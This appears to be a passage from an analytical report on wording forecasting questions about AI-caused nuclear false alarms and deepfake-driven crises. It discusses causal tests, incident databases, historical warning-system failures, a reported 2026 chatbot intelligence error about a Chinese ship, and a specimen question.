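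Lawyers generally use "proximate" to narrow the but-for test, counting a cause only if it is close enough to the harm. The tournament's rules instead define proximate cause through the but-for test, with some adjustments. The deaths must have been impossible or extremely unlikely without the "substantial involvement" of nuclear weapons, and that involvement must fall within the year before the event. This lets deaths from a nuclear winter count along with deaths from the explosions. By the tournament's rule of thumb, the weapons were not a proximate cause if they could have unexpectedly failed without making the event much less likely.

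The "extremely unlikely" standard would work for AI, and it is more realistic than "would not have happened" because nobody can prove that an alert could not have happened anyway. But the rule of thumb of imagining that the system failed would not work. A nuclear weapon that fails does not explode, so imagining its failure removes its effect. When a warning system fails, the failure is often the reason for the incident, so the author would have to imagine the AI absent or correct instead. The one-year limit would also need a clear starting point. Warning software may run for decades, so the year should be counted from when it produced the wrong output, not from when someone installed it.

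Under the narrower legal sense, an AI is a proximate cause only if no independent decision comes between its output and the event. The invented alert would probably not qualify, because an officer passed on the warning and a government acted on it. A nuclear launch that a president ordered after a false AI warning would probably not qualify either, so the clause would exclude most incidents that people worry about. A question writer could specify that a decision isn't independent if the person had no other information and no time to look for any, but an administrator would then have to reconstruct what an officer knew and thought during a few minutes of a secret event.

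The tournament's treatment of false alarms supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute excluded accidental detonations from its nuclear questions, but distinguished them from an intentional detonation in response to a false alarm, such as the Soviet one in 1983. On this view, an attack is intentional if a human decides to launch it, even on bad information.

### Action without approval, and the stated reason

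A question writer can avoid counterfactuals by asking whether a machine acted on its own. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* requires the AI to identify a human target and kill it without a human operator giving the final command. The market can still resolve YES if a human was watching but did not intervene in time. It excludes "AI that only recommends targets while a human manually authorizes the firing sequence." It also excludes deaths from software bugs, mechanical failures and unintended targeting that the AI's "core generative logic" did not drive.

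These rules would suit a question about automated launch, but they would exclude the invented alert, both because people made the decisions and because the misread cloud might count as a glitch. They would also exclude deepfakes and faulty intelligence summaries. But a question about "incidents" in general that required only that the AI acted without approval could resolve YES for something trivial, such as software locking the gate of a missile base by mistake. The lethal-strike market avoids this problem because it requires a death.

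The remaining option is to accept the actor's own explanation, as the Metaculus question about aggression over AI advances does. A question about false alarms could require the government to say that an AI error led to the alert. Pretexts would be a problem here too, since a government that raised readiness to frighten a rival might later blame the software. If the software really had misled the government, it would have good reason to say nothing, and then the question would resolve NO.

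### What counts as an AI incident

Organizations that collect reports of harm from AI have had to write causal clauses too. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't is an AI hazard, a category that explicitly includes near misses.

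*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's rule that the AI must be directly linked to the harm. There must be a clear chain of events from the AI's behavior to the harm, and the harm would not have occurred without that behavior (a but-for test). It isn't enough for the AI to be part of a system that caused harm. The framework also covers potential harm, and "harm near-miss" is its term for an event in which harm was imminent but did not occur.

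The OECD is therefore less strict about causation, while CSET gives more weight to events that end without harm. The invented alert hurt nobody, so the OECD would call it a hazard, not an incident. CSET could call it a near-miss if war was really imminent and the AI made the difference. If a bomber crew had died in a crash during the alert, and the AI's warning had been only one of several reasons for it, the OECD could record an incident while CSET might find no direct link. The OECD also counts psychological harm as harm to health, so an alert that terrified the public might be an incident, while an identical alert kept secret would be only a hazard.

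A forecasting question could skip these judgments by asking whether a particular database will list a nuclear event. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses between November 2020 and late 2025. But that database depends on journalism, so it overrepresents events that attract attention. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects incidents in real time from public sources, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Hoffmann and Frase note that two of the older databases both show a steep rise in incidents but give very different totals, probably because they define and collect harms differently. The choice of database could therefore change a question's answer even if the nuclear events were the same.

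### When the best answer is a probability

Even a perfectly clear but-for clause may leave an administrator with no way to tell what would have happened without the AI. Statistics about many similar events can help. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, defined the probability of necessity for this purpose. It is the probability that an event would not have happened without a suspected cause, given that the cause was present and the event did happen:

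PN = P(no alarm if the AI had been absent | the AI was present and there was an alarm)

Nobody can observe this directly, because the same satellite pass can't happen both with and without the AI. But it can be calculated from the rates of alarms under two assumptions. The passes with AI must be comparable to the passes without it, which would not be true if, say, operators switched the AI on only during crises. And the AI must never prevent an alarm that would have happened without it. The probability of necessity then equals the excess risk as a share of the total risk:

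PN = (rate with AI − rate without AI) / rate with AI

Suppose a warning system gives 3 false alarms per 1,000 sensor passes with machine learning and 2 without it. Two of every three false alarms with machine learning would have happened anyway, so the chance that any given one is AI-caused is (3 − 2) / 3, or one third.

The assumption that AI never prevents an alarm is doubtful, since reducing false alarms is one of the reasons to install it. Without that assumption, the same rates are consistent with any probability from one third to 1 that the AI caused a given alarm. The new software might raise the same two alarms as the old and add one, or it might correctly dismiss both old alarms and raise three new ones, all of them AI-caused. Even an AI that lowered the rate from 2 alarms to 1 could have caused every alarm that still occurred.

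Knowing that exactly one third of a system's false alarms are AI-caused would not be enough to resolve a YES/NO question. Suppose the question is whether there will be an AI-caused false alarm before 2030, and a single alarm becomes public. The rates are the same whether or not AI caused that alarm, so they can't determine the answer. An administrator might adopt the "more likely than not" standard that courts often use in civil cases. One third is below one half, so neither this alarm nor any other from the same system would count. After 300 alarms, the administrator would have recorded no AI-caused ones, although about 100 of them were. If the rate with AI were 5 per 1,000, the probability that AI caused a given alarm would be 60 percent, and the same rule would count every alarm.

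The rule gets worse when a single AI-caused event is enough to resolve the question YES. If ten alarms became public and each independently had a one-third chance of being AI-caused, there would be about a 98 percent chance that AI caused at least one. An administrator who judged the alarms one at a time would still resolve the question NO, because each alarm was probably not AI-caused.

Manifold allows a market to resolve to a percentage. When a trader suggested this for unclear cases, Eterevsky was willing to consider 50 percent but thought finer distinctions would be too subjective. A formula would remove the subjectivity, but it would require a nuclear warning system's false-alarm rates with and without AI, which a government is unlikely to publish.

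Investigators could do better with a recording of the data from the disputed alarm. Mishra and Reiner explain that rule-based software is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. If the old software was deterministic, running the recording through it would show definitively whether it would have raised an alarm too. However, only the government would have the recording, and the test would not show what the officers would have done that night with a different warning.

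### Which systems count as AI

The definition of AI can change the answer as much as the causal clause. Mishra and Reiner's primer covers a wide range of software:

| Type of system | How it works | Nuclear use that the primer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Applies instructions that a programmer wrote | Identifying missile launches and their trajectories |
| Expert system | Combines a store of specialist knowledge with rules for applying it | Improving awareness of a developing situation |
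| Traditional machine learning | Learns patterns from data, using features that people selected | Predicting equipment failures |
| Deep learning | Learns through neural networks with many layers | Recognizing complex patterns, such as acoustic or electromagnetic signals |

Rule-based automation and machine learning can overlap. The primer lists expert systems among deterministic programs, but also describes them as using machine learning and improving with experience. A question writer who excludes "rule-based automation" would have to decide whether the exclusion covers a system that applies written rules to learned data.

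Both Manifold markets are written with newer AI in mind, namely large language models, the deep-learning systems behind chatbots. Eterevsky requires a "sufficiently advanced AI model" and excludes ordinary software bugs and simple, narrow machine-learning programs such as speech recognition. The lethal-strike market requires a transformer (the neural-network design behind these models) or a similar system that can reason about meaning, and excludes standard computer vision.

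Either definition would fit NC3 poorly because the AI going into these systems is, according to Mishra and Reiner, narrow and designed for specific functions. A neural network that only classified heat signatures might cause a false alarm and still be too simple to count. IST's definition would cover neural networks but not that task. A definition that names a particular design can also go out of date before a reporting deadline in 2035. It would be safer to define AI as software whose behavior comes mainly from training on data, which covers old and new forms of machine learning and leaves out handwritten rules.

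The lethal-strike market has a good rule for secret systems. When a system's design is classified, the question can still resolve YES if credible reporting explicitly describes the system as generative AI or uses one of several listed terms. An administrator then needs only to read what journalists wrote. The risk is that journalists use these terms loosely.

### The Chinese ship

These clauses can now be tested on a real case. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) reports that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, after an intelligence report indicated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

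Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest summary of the story. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

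The verdicts below assume that CNN's account is accurate and that the event in question is the preparation to board.

| Causal clause | Does the episode count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI present | Yes | The analyst used AI twice |
| AI output relied on | Yes, unless the commanders had to know | They acted on a finding that came from the chatbot |
| But-for test, against a correct answer | Probably yes | The reported reason for boarding would have disappeared |
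| But-for test, against an analyst without AI | Unknown | The analyst might have made the same mistake |
| Proximate cause, with no independent decision in between | Probably no | The analyst circulated the report and others chose to act on it |
| AI acting without human approval | No | People took every step after the chatbot's answer |
| Actor's stated reason | No | No official had given a public explanation |

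Whether AI caused the episode depends on the middle rows. If the chatbot had answered correctly, there would have been no false finding to act on and, unless the military had other reasons to suspect the ship, no operation. It is much harder to say what an analyst without AI would have done. The manifest may have been ambiguous enough to mislead a person, or the analyst might never have checked it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". If that is right, the chatbot's main contribution may have been speed, and without it the same mistake might have appeared later or not at all. Estimating a probability of necessity would require the rates at which analysts misread manifests with and without chatbots, and nobody outside the military has those numbers.

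The second use of AI, formatting the report, probably helped the mistake get past commanders, who are used to trusting reports in the standard format. But the analyst could have formatted the report by hand, and it would have looked equally reliable. The formatting was therefore AI-touched, but AI probably wasn't necessary for its effect.

Hoffmann's study of incidents describes what happened better than a single cause would, because it distinguishes AI failures, such as errors and malfunctions, from failures of human oversight and notes that the two often occur together. The chatbot was wrong, and people who could have checked it did so only at the last moment. Hindustan Times adds that different parts of the government use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking their output.

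The episode could not resolve Eterevsky's market because its losses fell far short of $1 billion, but even though he was a careful administrator, two of his rulings on causation would conflict in this case. He said that using AI as a "research assistant" would not count, and the analyst used the chatbot in roughly that way. He also said that if people had failed to check on an AI as a contract required, the result would be a clear YES. The second ruling probably fits better, because the first answered a question about people who cause disasters on purpose. A trader who read only the summary of his comments in the market's description would probably think the first fits better.

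Press accounts also differ on how far AI was responsible. The headline of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, presents AI as the main actor, but the article stresses that the language model was under direct human supervision. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, while the text blames the chatbot. Each description is defensible under some wording of the causal clause, so an administrator can't resolve the question by quoting a headline.

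### Whether it was a nuclear incident

The false report was about components for a nuclear weapons program, and both countries involved have nuclear arms. But the reports mention no warning of a nuclear attack, no change in the readiness of nuclear forces and no failure in NC3. The episode was therefore not a nuclear false alarm in the usual sense of a false warning of attack or of preparation for one.

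A question about "an AI-related incident involving nuclear weapons" might resolve YES because of a cargo ship suspected of carrying nuclear components, since an administrator could reasonably say that such an incident involves nuclear weapons. Forecasters who had been thinking about missiles would then lose points. The question writer can prevent this by naming the event, such as a change in the readiness of nuclear forces, instead of describing its subject as "nuclear".

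One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Howard's clairvoyant, who knows only what happens, could not confirm this, because it depends on how China would have reacted to armed Americans on one of its ships and how the United States would then have responded. The preparations are much better material for a question, because the clairvoyant would know whether the aircraft took off.

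### Whether unnamed sources are enough

Everything publicly known about the episode comes from anonymous people who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and no official confirmation or denial appears to have followed. A Metaculus administrator could probably accept the story under the platform's definition of a credible source, but a Pentagon denial would make that harder.

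The lethal-strike market has a stricter standard. It requires a statement from a defense ministry, a report from a recognized international body, or investigative reporting from at least two major independent news organizations. Many outlets have covered the ship, but they were repeating CNN's account, so there is only one investigation and the episode fails. An administrator in a hurry could mistake that repetition for confirmation and pass it, so a question should ask for original reporting by two organizations.

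Outlets also introduced errors when they repeated the story. According to the headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, the report claimed that nuclear arms were on board, whereas CNN had described components of a weapons program. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* opens by claiming that the document almost started World War III. A question about a false report of a nuclear weapon could resolve YES based on TechRadar's headline and NO based on CNN's story.

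Some parts of the account also have more sources than others. According to Hindustan Times, four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board. Ynetnews attributes both claims to all four. If a question required three sources to confirm preparation to board, the answer would depend on which summary the administrator read.

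The delay before publication was short for a secret military episode, but a question that covered events before July 1, 2026 and required public evidence by the same date would still have resolved NO, because CNN published its story eleven weeks later. A reporting deadline one year after the event date would still leave time for a second news organization or an official inquiry to confirm what happened.

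Finally, suppose the causal clause read: "An AI system's incorrect output led to the action, and the action would not have occurred if the output had been correct, according to an official inquiry or original reporting by two independent news organizations." This clause specifies the comparison, a correct output, and whose judgment the administrator should accept. For preparations to board the Chinese ship, the account so far would support a YES on causation, but the evidence would fall short because it comes from one news organization rather than two.

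## Writing criteria for nuclear false alarms

Nuclear false alarms range from a computer error that lasts six seconds to a warning that sends bomber crews running to their aircraft. A question has to name a rung on the ladder between them:

- a sensor or computer gives a false indication
- duty officers treat it as a possible attack
- senior officers join a formal conference to assess it
- someone tells the head of government or a close adviser
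- forces move, for example when crews start their engines or aircraft take off

### How the rung changes the base rate

The best figures come from a report by two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the warning system after two false alarms in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* describes three kinds of conference call between command posts. In a missile display conference, duty officers compare what their screens show. A threat assessment conference brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and takes the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference adds the president.

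| Event | January 1979 to June 1980 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference of any kind | 3,850 | About 2,570 |
| Missile display conference about a possible threat to North America | 147 | 98 |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 | 2.7 |
| Forces moved | At least 3 | At least 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 (none had ever met) | 0 |

A question about whether the American system would have a "false alarm" in the following year could therefore have been almost certain to resolve YES or NO, depending on how it defined the term. If threat assessment conferences occur at random an average of 2.7 times a year, the chance of at least one in a year is about 93 percent. Most of the 3,850 calls were not false alarms in any useful sense, since officers also held them when someone repositioned a sensor. Hardly any data exist for the lowest level of false alarm. NORAD kept no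 records of false data generated by its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year.

Escalation steps don't always happen in order. On June 3, 1980, the duty officer at the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference to end the incident, when every command post already believed that the data were wrong. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A question that required a threat assessment conference would have counted this incident even though nobody on the call feared an attack, so the criteria should also cover what officials believed when they acted.

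Official sources can disagree about how far an alarm escalated. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, lists five threat assessment conferences, while Hart and Goldwater list four. The extra one is for the alarm of June 6, 1980, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, puts the alarm below that level. A question asking whether there would be more than four such conferences would have resolved YES using GAO's count and NO using Hart and Goldwater's.

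### Nine alarms and when they became public

The table gives the furthest point each alarm is known to have reached. The American entries before 2018 rely mainly on Hart and Goldwater and on *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The Soviet and Russian entries come from Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

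| Date | Cause | Furthest point reached | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A US radar took a falling rocket body for a missile launched by a submarine | Threat assessment conference; a White House aide got a phone call | By October 1980 |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live system | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | November 11, 1979 |
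| March 15, 1980 | One of four Soviet training launches seemed to threaten North America | Threat assessment conference | By October 1980 |
| May 28, 1980 | Fault in a NORAD communications device | Computer error only | 2012 |
| June 3, 1980 | Faulty chip in the same device | Bomber crews started their engines; a command aircraft took off | June 6, 1980 |
| June 6, 1980 | The same chip, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error | Bomber crews started their engines | By June 18, 1980 |
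| September 26, 1983 | Soviet satellite software misread a signal in difficult lighting | The General Staff's central command post | By 1993 |
| January 25, 1995 | Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket | A command center in Moscow; the president's role is disputed | The same day |
| January 13, 2018 | A worker at Hawaii's emergency agency sent a real alert during a drill | People's phones across Hawaii | At once |

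An alarm can become public long before people learn which officials it reached. The November 1979 alarm was in the newspapers within two days, but sources told the *New York Times* that it had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. In a 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates this call to November 9, 1979, but the passage it quotes gives no date. The hour fits at least as well with the alarm of June 3, 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. Gates's mention of exercise tapes, however, fits only November. A question about whether the November alarm had reached the president's closest advisers would have resolved NO in 1980 on the newspaper's account, and the evidence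 for YES is still uncertain because the call may have come during the June alarm.

The 1995 case probably involved the opposite error. The day after the rocket launch, Russian President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his commanders. Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, reports that no independent source has confirmed this, and cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day after the incident. A question that relied on government confirmation, as many criteria do, would have resolved YES based on a claim that is probably false.

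### What the delays mean for a five-year question

Suppose a question had opened on January 1, 1979 and closed five years later, counting only alarms that had been reported by the closing date. Of the eight alarms these sources describe from that period, five would have counted, all of them American. The other three were the six-second error of May 1980 and two Soviet alarms, from March 1979 and September 1983. In the March incident, a Soviet radar unit processed a missile trajectory meant for calibration as if it were real. Anyone relying on the question's results would have concluded that the Soviet warning system never failed, but Podvig reports that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity.

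Podvig's source for the March 1979 alarm is a Russian book from 2003. The same book describes an alarm in January 1978, when a radar commander ran training data to impress a visiting party official and the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack. Eleven alarms, including the one in January 1978, have rough disclosure dates. Seven became public within about a year, and the other four may have taken from ten to 32 years. Moving the reporting deadline from one year after the event to five would therefore not have changed any answer.

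This gap could shrink if someone found earlier reports of the Soviet alarms. The list also leaves out every alarm that is still secret. Bennett, a political scientist, argues similarly that because some records are classified, the known close calls are a biased sample and their number can only be a lower bound.

Forecasters therefore have to estimate two things, whether an alarm will happen and whether anyone will report it in time. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a qualifying alarm in five years, and one in three would become public before the deadline. The right forecast is about 13 percent. If the question then resolves NO, the chance that an alarm happened falls only from 40 percent to 31 percent:

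P(alarm | NO) = (0.40 × 2/3) / (1 − 0.40 × 1/3) ≈ 0.31

A NO resolution would be much better evidence that nothing happened if the question asked about events that tend to leak. All three American false alarms known to have caused force movements were in the press within two weeks. The error of May 28, 1980 came from the same device as two of those alarms, but officers recognized it immediately and took no action, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to Carter. That error stayed secret until 2012. These are only three cases from a country with an aggressive press, so the pattern may not hold for China or North Korea.

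### What counts as a near miss

Historians disagree about which past false alarms were near misses, or whether any were. A question about whether there will be a "near miss" could therefore be hard to resolve, even though it addresses the danger of war, which is why people care about false alarms.

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that error or miscalculation nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons several times, and that the world has been lucky. It says individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or more tense relations. He also criticizes officials for blaming a chip or a wrong tape instead of how they had designed and run the system. GAO went further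 than most government sources and wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis".

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that none came very close to nuclear use because the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was not close to nuclear war in June 1980. An opinion article in Warrior Maven, a defense news site, draws the same conclusion from their finding that no missile attack conference had ever met. That finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the procedure had existed for ten years by then, a true rate of 0.3 conferences a year would leave about a one in twenty chance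 of seeing none.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the 1983 alarm. In the usual version, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, prevented a nuclear war by reporting that the alarm was false. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, because an alarm could not lead directly to a launch. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the top leaders issued a "preliminary command" that switched on the channels for it. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. The most serious step anyone could realistically have taken that night was to issue the preliminary command, and Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered it. He also believes that others would have recognized the alarm as false without Petrov.

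Podvig's case is stronger than the usual version because it rests on how the system worked rather than on one man's importance in it. But he also says documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, so a lack of evidence about what the General Staff considered doesn't settle much. Soviet procedure is also an uncertain guide to current Russian procedure. Since 2020, Russia has explicitly reserved the right in its doctrine to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig doubts this has become the preferred option.

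Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret cases where a person caught the error. Hart and Goldwater treat this as the system working properly, since people were included in it for that purpose. Chatham House treats it as luck, because another person might have acted differently.

Both sides could also be right. If each threat assessment conference had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in war, Tertrais's verdict would be true of each one, but forty years of conferences at the 1979 and 1980 rate would carry a total risk of about 1 percent. A question writer can avoid the dispute by asking about something visible, such as whether bomber crews started their engines.

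The facts may also be disputed. In December 1979, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen a "very high probability" that the November warning was false. But according to the headline of another National Security Archive posting, eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, NORAD had concluded that an attack was underway. If a criterion depended on what officers believed at the time, the resolver would have to choose between these accounts.

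### Finding the fault

If a future false alarm passes through a machine-learning system, investigators will have to work out whether the error came from the model, the hardware, the data or an operator. Earlier investigations of much simpler computers did not always find the source.

Sources disagree about the cause of the November 1979 alarm, which is often blamed on a person. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion and says that test software simulating an attack was "inexplicably transferred" to the live display. Four months after the alarm, NORAD's commander still wasn't sure whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, and engineers could never reproduce the failure.

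The June 1980 alarms depended on both a faulty chip and NORAD's choice of test message. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, in a device that prepared messages for other command posts, replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages reported 2 or 200 missiles. The Pentagon named both causes, while GAO attributed the recent failures to procedural errors and software design. A question that asked whether "hardware failure" would cause an alarm could therefore have resolved either way.

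If an AI system was involved, a recording of its input data would let investigators run the same version of the model again and compare the result with what the operators saw.

| Source of the error | Closest past case | What the recording would show |
|---|---|---|
| Data | November 1979 | The model reports an attack, but the input did not come from real sensors |
| Model | September 1983 | The input is real and the model repeats its mistake |
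| Hardware after the model | June 1980 | The model reports no attack, but a different message reached the command posts |
| Operator | Hawaii, 2018 | Nothing in the data called for an alert |

The 1983 false alarm is the closest match to an AI failure, although its software was not a modern machine-learning system. The crew checked the equipment and programs and found no malfunction, but a commission later concluded that the software had misprocessed a signal in unusual light.

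With a trained model, the line between a data fault and a model fault is less clear, because the model's behavior comes from its training data. In 1960, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack. If a trained model made that mistake because its training data included no moonrises, an engineer might call it a data problem. The criteria should count errors caused by poor training data as model faults, and only false or corrupted input at the time of the alarm as a data fault.

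Intermittent hardware faults are harder to deal with. By July 1980, NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests. A similar chip in the computer running the model could corrupt its output once, then work normally when investigators replayed the recording. They could rule out a consistent error by the model but might never prove what had happened. A question therefore needs a rule for alarms whose cause remains unknown.

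### Alarms that never happen

The false alarms that AI prevents leave no record, because nobody calls a conference when the software correctly dismisses a glint of sunlight that an older program would have flagged.

A fall in the total number of alarms would not show how many AI had prevented, because the total also changes for other reasons. There were 78 display conferences about possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, a 77 percent rise in the yearly rate without any machine learning. If a new filter had cut the 1980 number by a third, the yearly rate would still have risen. Changes in record-keeping can also affect the count. NORAD began recording its computer errors after the June 1980 alarms, which would have made errors appear more common even if nothing else had changed.

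A warning system that raises fewer alarms may also be worse, because a filter can reduce alarms simply by ignoring more detections. Hart and Goldwater describe a constant tension between missing a launch and overwhelming officers with irrelevant detections. The only good way to tell whether new software is better is to run it alongside the old software, log every disagreement and check which was right. A military could do this, but it probably wouldn't publish the log.

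AI that prevents most false alarms might also make the remaining ones more dangerous. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the things that reduced the risk, because operators expected malfunctions and read strange signals with that in mind. Petrov doubted a satellite system that had been in service for less than a year. An officer who has seen no false alarms for ten years may be much quicker to believe the next one. This is speculation, since there is no public data on how officers respond to AI warnings, but it is another reason not to assume that few alarms mean a low risk of war.

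### A specimen question

**Will a nuclear-armed state move its nuclear forces in response to a false missile warning caused by an AI error, between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031?**

- **Event.** A state's military receives a warning that missiles are attacking it or are about to, when none are. Drills and alerts sent only to the public do not count.
- **Threshold.** Because of the warning, and before its commanders have judged it false, the state orders nuclear bomber crews to start their engines or take off, sends up an airborne command post, or raises the readiness of missile or submarine crews. Holding a conference or informing a leader is not enough.
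- **AI system.** Software whose behavior comes mainly from training on data.
- **Cause.** The system received real sensor data and wrongly identified an attack, and the forces would not have moved if its output had been correct. Mistakes caused by poor training data count. False input, hardware faults and errors that arise after the system has given its output do not.
- **Evidence.** The event, threshold and cause must each have support from an official inquiry, a statement by the state's government, or original reporting by two independent news organizations. If an official technical inquiry contradicts other sources on the cause, the inquiry prevails.
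- **Reporting deadline.** January 1, 2034. If no qualifying alarm is public by then, the question resolves NO. If an alarm meets the threshold but its cause is still unknown, the question is annulled, unless another alarm qualifies.

The deadline is two years after the last possible event because past alarms became public either quickly or after a decade or more. Two years also leaves time for an inquiry. Hart and Goldwater published their report four months after the June 1980 alarms.

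Question writers can test the criteria by moving the period to 1979 through 1983 and the reporting deadline to January 1, 1986, and assuming that the warning software of the time had learned from data.

The alarm of June 3, 1980 meets the event and threshold criteria. The display at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, and the duty controller there ordered bomber crews to start their engines before the command posts had agreed that the data were wrong. The takeoff of the command aircraft in the Pacific would not have met the threshold, because it came after the all-clear. Evidence was plentiful within weeks. But the alarm would not resolve the question YES, because it fails the cause criterion. The software that analyzed the sensor data had found no attack, and a faulty chip changed the message afterwards.

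The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983 meets the cause criterion, since the satellite data were real and the software misread them. It doesn't meet the threshold, because nothing suggests that any forces moved. Lowering the threshold to any warning that reaches a national command center would include it, but the United States would then have had about a hundred candidate events a year. Even with the lower threshold, the question would have resolved NO in 1986, because the earliest account Podvig cites of the software error appeared in 1993.

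## Writing criteria for crises set off by deepfakes

A warning center logs its data and records who joined which call. A leader who believes a fake video for twenty minutes may leave no record at all. To say that a deepfake set off a crisis is to make five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- somebody fabricated the video, recording or image
- AI made the fabricated part
- an official saw it, or heard what it showed
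- the official believed it
- the state did something it would not otherwise have done

### Proving that officials saw a deepfake

Fact-checkers can usually expose a fabrication quickly. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake video showed Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It spread on the night of May 7, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. By May 9, Chatterjee (2025) had reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that the voice was AI-generated and didn't match the lip movements.

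A fabricated picture can show something true. Early in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, an AI mock-up showed damage to a US naval base in Bahrain. In The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026), an analyst at Janes, a defense intelligence company, says the image turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened". An official who believed it would have been right about the base. The criteria should therefore require both that someone fabricated the media and that its central claim was false. Whether the claim was false can be hard to check in wartime. The same analyst says the US government had effectively told satellite companies not to release images related to the conflict.

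AI involvement is easier to assume than to prove. On June 5, 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. It announced a Ukrainian invasion and declared martial law in three regions. Semafor and DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023) called it a deepfake, but Bloomberg reported no indication of how the broadcast came to include Putin's voice and image. Accounts also differ on mobilization. Semafor reported that the fake Putin warned he would order it, while Erin Dumbacher wrote in a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, which Dnes.bg ran in Bulgarian, that he announced it. A question about a "fake mobilization order" could therefore resolve either way.

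Dumbacher also explains how a deepfake could reach an American president. If early-warning sensors reported an attack, officials would try to confirm it from classified and unclassified sources, including foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. Officers and civilian officials would then decide what to pass upward. A president could therefore act on one sentence in a briefing, based on a deepfake, without watching the clip. The criteria should therefore cover officials who only heard what the clip showed.

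Sharing a deepfake is much weaker evidence that someone believes it. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes. During the Iran war, Dan Scavino, a White House deputy chief of staff, shared an AI video of cardboard copies of Iran's new supreme leader rolling off a production line. The National writes that he clearly found it funny, and nobody would take the post as a sign that he believed it.

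### Why belief is hard to document

A government that admits it was fooled embarrasses itself, shows its rivals which sources its officials watch, and invites another attempt. Governments can also gain by calling genuine footage fake. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), which discusses the Iran war, argues that generative AI lets every side replace documented reality with "permanent doubt". If a state raises its alert level over genuine footage of a rival's missile launchers, and the rival dismisses the footage as AI-made, a careless administrator could wrongly record a crisis set off by a deepfake.

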